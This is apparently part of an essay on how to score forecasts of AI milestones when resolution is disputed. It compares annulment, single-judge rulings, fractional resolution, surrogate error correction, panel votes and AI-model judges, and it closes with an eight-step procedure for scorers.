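Metaculus tries to avoid cancelling questions. If a source disappears or becomes inadequate, its staff normally look for a functional equivalent, which on the OSWorld question would probably have meant the repaired test. They may also clarify an open question, preferably before many people have made forecasts based on a different interpretation. According to *Question writing*, Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. It makes exceptions for questions it considers important enough, and a question about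 whether an agent can do a software engineer's job would probably need an exception.

Manifold's *FAQ* advises resolving a yes/no question fully to yes or no unless there is a good reason to use a percentage. It also tells creators not to write questions that rely on annulment, but the 2026 OSWorld market's criteria call for "N/A" if anyone substantially changes the benchmark. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* expects creators to clarify vague criteria and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets.

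### Annulment

Annulling a question removes it from both the total score and the number of questions. If a is the chance of a clear "yes" and b the chance of a clear "no", the best forecast is a ÷ (a + b), which gives the 50% in the first table. The forecaster is then estimating the chance of a "yes" given that nobody disputes the result, which is a different question from the one asked.

This does little harm if disputes are equally common among successes and failures. But disputes about AI milestones often concern near-successes. People can argue for months about an agent that does most of the job, or does all of it with some help, but not about one that fails completely.

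Annulling disputed questions can reverse the apparent direction of a forecasting error. Suppose forecasters give each of 20 milestones a 40% chance, so they expect eight successes. Six clearly succeed, ten clearly fail and four are disputed. If the disputed four are annulled, six of the remaining 16 have succeeded, or 37.5%, and the forecasters seem to have expected slightly too much progress. If better evidence later shows that AI had reached three of those four, the true share is nine in 20, or 45%, and they had expected slightly too little.

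Annulling even a few questions can noticeably change the measured share of successes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of questions and that about 30% of its yes/no questions resolve "yes". Out of 100 yes/no questions, about 28 would then resolve "yes", 64 would resolve "no" and eight would be annulled. The share of successes would be 28% if none of those eight had been successes and 36% if all of them had.

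Annulment also lets people escape losing bets. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay by the Manifold user dreev, imagines someone who creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on "yes". The creator wins if aliens arrive, and otherwise complains that nobody said the aliens had to be extraterrestrial and asks for everyone's money back. Metaculus describes a milder form of the problem, in which a question has no clear way to resolve as "no", so it can realistically only resolve as "yes" or be annulled. The best forecast on such a question is 100%, however unlikely the event.

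The essay suggests annulling a forecast only if the ambiguity was equally likely whatever the outcome. A benchmark's website shutting down for lack of money might pass that test. A dispute over whether an agent had too much help usually wouldn't, because it arises only if the agent did well.

When rulings are expensive, a better way to decide which questions go unscored is to select them at random. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in which forecasters predicted whether findings from about 3,000 social science papers would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. The project had money to check only about 250. One solution the paper describes is to choose at random which findings to check and divide each payoff by the chance of selection. If a finding has a 5% chance of being checked, a correct forecast pays 20 times as much, so forecasters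 have the same incentive as if every finding were checked.

A scorer could do this with disputed milestones that are expensive to test, such as organising a wedding. But the scores would be noisier, because a single check can count as much as 20 ordinary questions.

### One judge's ruling

If one judge decides, the Brier score is (p − r)², where r is 1 if the judge rules "yes" and 0 otherwise. Every question gets a score, unlike when ambiguous questions are annulled. But forecasters get the best expected score by giving the chance that the judge will rule "yes", which can differ from the chance that AI will reach the milestone.

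Suppose the judge rejects 20% of real successes, perhaps because they lack a public demonstration, and accepts 5% of failures. A forecaster who thinks the milestone has an 80% chance should say

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65.

A forecaster who thinks AI has an 80% chance of reaching a milestone might forecast 65% to allow for a strict judge. Anyone who reads the 65% as a belief about AI will underestimate the forecaster's confidence. If forecasters don't allow for the judge's strictness, they will say 80%, and their record will make them seem to expect faster progress than actually occurs.

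A Polymarket dispute shows how much can depend on the ruling. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with more than $200 million in trades on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Some traders called this a suit, and others said it lacked a tie or wasn't a matching set. The token holders ruled "no", and traders complained that the process was subjective and that too few people controlled it.

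Adding more voters doesn't necessarily fix this. According to Kota, Polymarket's system takes tokens away from people who vote incorrectly. Since the vote decides what is correct, each voter has a reason to guess how the others will vote, as well as to look at the evidence. Most outcomes never go to a vote, because people dispute only about 1.5% of the results proposed in that system.

Naming the judge in advance at least lets everyone forecast the same thing. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to decide. They had not chosen the arbiter when they made the bet, so neither could tailor a forecast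 to the arbiter's judgment, but they also didn't know exactly what they were betting on.

A judge should also say how they choose between interpretations. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay about AI, uses the meaning a careful reader would have taken at the time. The rule is sensible because it stops writers from claiming later that they meant something safer, but a judge in 2026 still has to imagine how a careful reader would have understood the essay in 2024. The scorecard's only "Wrong" verdict depends on this choice of interpretation.

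### Fractional resolution

Instead of forcing a "yes" or "no", judges can give a probability q that AI reached the milestone. The scorer then calculates what the forecast would score under each answer and weights the two by q:

expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Expanding the squares gives p² − 2pq + q. As in the earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty, this equals

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

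If the forecast is 80% and the judges are at 60%, the score is 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28. The same forecast would score 0.04 after a "yes" and 0.64 after a "no".

The second term, q(1 − q), is the same for everyone who answered the question, so it raises everyone's average without affecting who did better. Even someone who said exactly 60% would score 0.24. A scorer should report how much of the average comes from doubt about the outcomes, or readers may blame the forecasters for that part.

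Some scorers might drop that term and treat 0.6 as the outcome, which gives a score of only 0.04. That makes sense if q measures how much of the job the agent did, but if q is a probability, it makes the forecaster's record look too good. A forecast of 50% would get a perfect score whenever judges also put the probability that the milestone was met at 50%, even though nobody knows whether the forecaster was right to be unsure.

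The distinction between probability and degree also matters to the judges. In dreev's suggestion, resolving a question as "75% YES" means that the event partly happened. A judge who is 75% sure that it fully happened would give the same number, but new evidence could later change that judge's estimate to 0% or 100%.

Fractional resolution gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe only if they trust the judges' probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI will reach a milestone but expects timid judges to settle on 60%. Forecasting 100% gives an expected Brier score of 0.40, while forecasting 60% gives 0.24, which is better. Timid judges therefore give forecasters a reason to move their forecasts towards 50%. The scorer can check whether judges are timid by measuring their calibration on milestones that later evidence settles.

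The method also works for brackets. In one snapshot of Manifold's OSWorld market, traders gave an 83% chance to a best score of 70–80% and a 7% chance to 60–70%. The result falls in one or the other of these brackets depending on how the rules are read. The snapshot dates from after the deadline, so these probabilities only illustrate the arithmetic. The 70% in the table is an assumption.

| Ruling | Calculation | Log score |
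|---|---|---|
| 70–80% | ln 0.83 | −0.19 |
| 60–70% | ln 0.07 | −2.66 |
| Judges 70% confident in 70–80% | 0.7 × (−0.19) + 0.3 × (−2.66) | −0.93 |
| Annulled | – | None |

Equal odds on all seven brackets would score −1.95. The traders did much better than that if the higher bracket is ruled correct, and much worse if the lower one is. With fractional resolution, they beat equal odds as long as the judges give the higher bracket at least a 29% chance. A scorer who can't decide whether that chance is 50% or 90% can still conclude that the traders did better than equal odds.

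If traders had known that judges would be 70% confident in the higher bracket, they could have improved their score from −0.93 to −0.72 by splitting their 90% in the same proportion, with 63% on the higher bracket and 27% on the lower. But if the question had resolved fully to 70–80%, that split would have scored −0.46 instead of −0.19. Traders therefore need to know in advance whether a fractional ruling is possible.

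### Strict and loose readings

When a question's wording is unclear, a single probability can hide disagreement about how to read it. Two judges may agree on every fact about an AI system and still rule differently because one allows ten attempts and the other allows one. In that case, scoring the forecast under both readings and reporting the range is more informative.

For a yes/no question, the Brier scores for "no" and "yes" are p² and (1 − p)². The difference between them is

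(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p.

A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is ruled to have been met, so a scorer can grade it without settling the dispute. The score for a 10% forecast differs by 0.8 depending on the ruling, which is why a single ruling had such a large effect on Levermore's score for the 2016 survey. A scorer with limited time should investigate the disputed milestones whose forecasts were furthest from 50%.

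The range for a whole list can be misleadingly narrow. Suppose two milestones are disputed, one forecast at 20% and the other at 80%.

| Rulings | Score at 20% | Score at 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "no" (strict) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Both "yes" (loose) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Only the 80% milestone reached | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Only the 20% milestone reached | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

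Consistently strict and consistently loose rulings give the same average score, but if only one milestone was reached, the forecaster did either very well or very badly, depending on which one. The scorer should report these two extremes as well as the strict and loose scores.

State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) is a real record that includes partial successes. It grades the report's own predictions and gives a reason for each verdict. The predictions have no probabilities, so the table gives the share that came true. We calculated the loose figures, and all three figures for 2025, from the published verdicts.

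| Predictions from | Hits | Partial | Misses | Strict | Half credit | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The 2025 predictions did much worse than the earlier ones if partly right predictions count as wrong, but slightly better if they count as right. Half credit gives a figure in between, but it doesn't settle whether the writers are getting better or worse, because half of the 2025 predictions were partly right. To find out, a reader would have to look at the five partial verdicts themselves.

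A range of scores alone isn't enough to rank forecasters or show them which probability to report. If the scorer promises to average the strict and loose scores, a forecaster who thinks the strict version has a 30% chance and the loose version a 70% chance should report 50%. Asking for both probabilities would be better, because each could be scored separately and readers would learn how much the forecaster thinks the wording matters.

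More detailed rules leave less room for conflicting readings, but they can also move a question away from what people wanted to know. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* gives the example of a Kalshi market on whether student debt would be forgiven. The more conditions a writer adds, the more likely the rules are to produce a different answer from the one the headline suggests.

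### Correcting for known errors

If a scorer knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, a formula can remove the resulting bias. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to do this. Let e₁ be the chance that the judge rejects a real success and e₀ the chance that the judge accepts a failure. S₁ is the ordinary score the forecast would get if the true answer were "yes", and S₀ the score if it were "no". The corrected score is

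The forecast's score is
[(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁) after a ruling of "yes", and
[(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] ÷ (1 − e₀ − e₁) after a ruling of "no".

To see why this works, suppose AI really reached the milestone. The judge says "yes" with probability 1 − e₁ and "no" with probability e₁. Weighting the two corrected scores by those probabilities gives a numerator of

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀)S₁ − (1 − e₁)e₁S₀ + e₁(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₁e₀S₁.

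The two S₀ terms cancel, leaving S₁ multiplied by (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀, which simplifies to 1 − e₀ − e₁. Dividing by the same quantity gives S₁, the ordinary score against the true outcome. The proof for a real failure is the same with the labels swapped. Because the expected score equals the ordinary score in both cases, forecasters again do best by reporting their real belief about the milestone.

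The judge in the earlier example rejects 20% of successes and accepts 5% of failures. For a forecast of 80%, the ordinary Brier scores are 0.04 for "yes" and 0.64 for "no".

| | Ruling "yes" | Ruling "no" | Average if reached | Average if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Corrected score | −0.12 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Without the correction, a forecaster whose milestone was reached gets an average score of 0.16, four times what they should get. The corrected averages are exactly right. However, a single corrected score can be negative, unlike an ordinary Brier score, so only averages over many questions are very informative.

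The correction also makes scores noisier. The gap between the two possible scores here grows from 0.60 to 0.80, because the formula divides it by 0.75. If the judge made each kind of mistake 30% of the time, the gap would grow to 1.50. If the two error rates added up to 1, the judge would be equally likely to say "yes" whether or not AI reached the milestone, and the formula would divide by zero.

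Finding the error rates is harder. An expert can carefully check a random sample of rulings. Liu and Chen instead have three judges rule separately on many questions, which works without knowing the correct answers. The scorer counts how often a given judge says "yes", how often a given pair both do, and how often all three do. If AI reached 40% of the milestones and each judge had the error rates above, those shares would be 35%, 25.8% and 20.5%. The scorer can calculate the error rates from the three shares.

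The same shares would appear if AI had reached 60% of the milestones and the judges had accepted only 5% of successes but 80% of failures. The scorer therefore has to know whether AI reached more or less than half of them.

Liu and colleagues used a version of this method to award monthly prizes in the replication project, long before most outcomes could be known. The resulting forecasts agreed closely with market prices. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate, since a crowd and a market can make the same mistakes.

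The three-judge method assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, one judge's mistakes don't make another's more likely. This is doubtful if they all read the same company announcement. When judges make the same mistakes, they agree more often, so the method underestimates their error rates. More fundamentally, the correction assumes that a true answer exists. It can help if a judge missed evidence that an agent passed a test, but it can't determine whether "passed" should include passing within ten attempts.

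### Panel opinion

A question about AI progress as a whole may never have an objective answer. Forecasters can instead predict what a group of people will say, and are scored against the group's answer. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) discuss such "intersubjective" measures as a way to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described three scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match in 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it outdoes any human software engineer. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%.

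The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that an expected share of votes isn't a probability. In late 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The difference can be large. Suppose an expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. If the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected vote share is

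0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

An expert who had the same view of the panel but answered 23% would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The 90% and 20% are invented, and nobody asked the panel for its own figures, so readers can't convert the published result into a probability.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which the institute uses, it is the probability-weighted average share, 36% in the example. Under absolute error, it would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. Few people are likely to work this out during a long survey. At least one superforecaster who took part later said he had misread the question, so the answers probably mix vote shares with ordinary probabilities.

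Researchers at the institute defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that without a vote there would be nothing to score. They also argued that an expert's forecast of what colleagues will think is useful even if that expert is too stubborn to change their own mind. Both are reasonable arguments for asking about the vote, but neither justifies leaving out the expert's own view. One of the critics proposed asking for both.

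According to one of the institute's researchers, some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025, while some critics thought it unlikely even by 2030. If people disagree that much about the present, a panel vote in 2030 will partly measure how they read the scenarios rather than progress. Panellists could also vote to make their old forecasts look right, though one vote among hundreds would have little effect.

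### AI models as judges

Rulings take time, so some researchers have tried having AI models make them. Kota gave three models the same search results and had them rule on 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4%. Always answering "no" would have been right 59% of the time.

The vote added so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes (their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69). Letting them debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because models that had been right switched to the wrong answers of confident models.

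Agreement was still a useful signal. On the 47% of questions where all three models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. The overall result implies that the weighted vote was right on only about 71% of the rest. The three models were small or fairly old, so current ones would probably do better. But only ten of the questions were about science and technology, so the study is weak evidence about AI milestones.

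Wen and colleagues chose a harder test, 259 disputed Polymarket questions. Five models agreed with the token holders' final rulings on 71% to 90% of them. This doesn't prove the models were right, because the token holders may have been wrong, as many traders thought they were about the suit. The models were told to use only information from before the vote, but they searched the live web, so some may also have seen the result.

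A model can give the same answer every time and still be unreliable. One of the five gave the same ruling in all three attempts on 86% of the questions, but agreed with the token holders on only 71%. Running one model several times therefore mostly measures its consistency.

AI judges also seem unlikely to rule that a question can't be answered. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro to resolve 1,499 questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. The copies disagreed on 131 questions. Even the two copies with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70. The tiebreaker annulled five questions, and without it, none would have been annulled.

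An expert then checked 100 of the questions by hand and thought three should have been annulled, but the system had annulled only one of them. The expert's rate would mean about 45 annulments across the full set instead of five. The system also got one "yes" and one "no" wrong, making four errors in 100. One error of each kind is too few to estimate the rates that Liu and Chen's correction needs.

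Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question. At that speed, one person could judge all 32 tasks in the 2016 AI Impacts survey in about seven hours. Those tasks are vague and would take longer, but a list that short hardly needs automation. For a list like this, AI models are more useful for finding evidence and flagging disputes than for making the rulings. For example, two models disagreed about the birthday party in Cotra's forecasts, which was a good reason for a person to look more closely.

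Models are less good at spotting ambiguous questions in advance. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, and the best model classified only 57% of them correctly. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to filter out ambiguous questions. They estimate that 3.9% of the remaining questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. But the uncertainty range, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate, so the filter may not have helped.

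### A procedure for scorers

The following procedure combines these methods for a list of AI milestones.

1. **Fix the list before looking at results.** Include every milestone from the original source, with its exact wording, the date of the forecast and the date of the check.
2. **Write down the plausible readings.** For each milestone, state what a strict and a loose judge would require, including the number of attempts, the budget and the amount of human help. Choose as the main reading the one a careful reader would have taken from the question when it was asked.
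3. **Get separate rulings.** Ask at least three people who haven't seen the forecasts for a probability that AI met each reading, and don't let them confer until they have answered. AI models can gather evidence and give additional rulings, preferably using models from different companies. A person should check every disagreement and a random sample of the cases where all the judges agree.
4. **Separate doubts about facts from doubts about wording.** If the facts are unclear, average the judges' probabilities and use the expected score. If the wording is unclear, calculate a score for each reading.
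5. **Correct for errors only with good evidence.** Use the surrogate formula if a large enough check has measured both error rates and they add up to well below 1. Otherwise, report the uncorrected score and say which kind of mistake is more likely.
6. **Annul as little as possible.** Do it only if the problem was equally likely whether or not AI reached the milestone. List each annulled question with the scores it would have had under "yes" and "no".
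7. **Publish the range.** Next to the main score, give the scores under all-strict and all-loose rulings and the best and worst possible scores. Show how many milestones AI reached under each, compared with the number forecasters expected.
8. **Score the baseline in the same way.** Apply every set of rulings to a simple alternative, such as the same probability for every milestone. If the forecasters beat it under some rulings and lose to it under others, leave the comparison open.
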